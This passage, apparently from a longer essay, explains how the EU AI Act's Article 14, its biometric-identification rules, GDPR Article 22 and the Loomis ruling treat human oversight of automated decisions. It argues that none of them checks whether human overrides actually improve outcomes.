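The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, lending, policing and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

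Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which would mean that Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

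Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it does not mention the opposite mistake of relying too much on oneself. Overseers can overrule the system, and the article does not require anyone to check whether they were right to. The duty to help them understand what the system can do may restrain them a little. A reviewer who knows that a machine is right 95% of the time has some reason to hesitate before overruling it, though less if she believes she is right 99% of the time.

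The Act's rules on identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, come closer to the principle of review by someone else. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control. The two people may still make the same mistake if both see the machine's suggested match first.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

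The word "solely" creates the problem that Green describes, because an organisation could try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities have said that the employee's review must be more than a token gesture, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Neither the guidance nor the ruling requires anyone to check whether the employee's changes improve the decisions.

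American courts have also treated human judgement as a safeguard without testing it. In *State v. Loomis*, which Woods discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program's risk scores but held that a score must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must therefore also use their own judgement, whether or not it improves the decision.

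Lawmakers could address people's over-reliance on their own judgment by requiring organisations to record every override and later check how many were right. A hospital that learns within a year which patients had cancer could do this fairly easily, but a court would find it harder and would need the kind of comparison between strict and lenient judges that Angelova and colleagues made.
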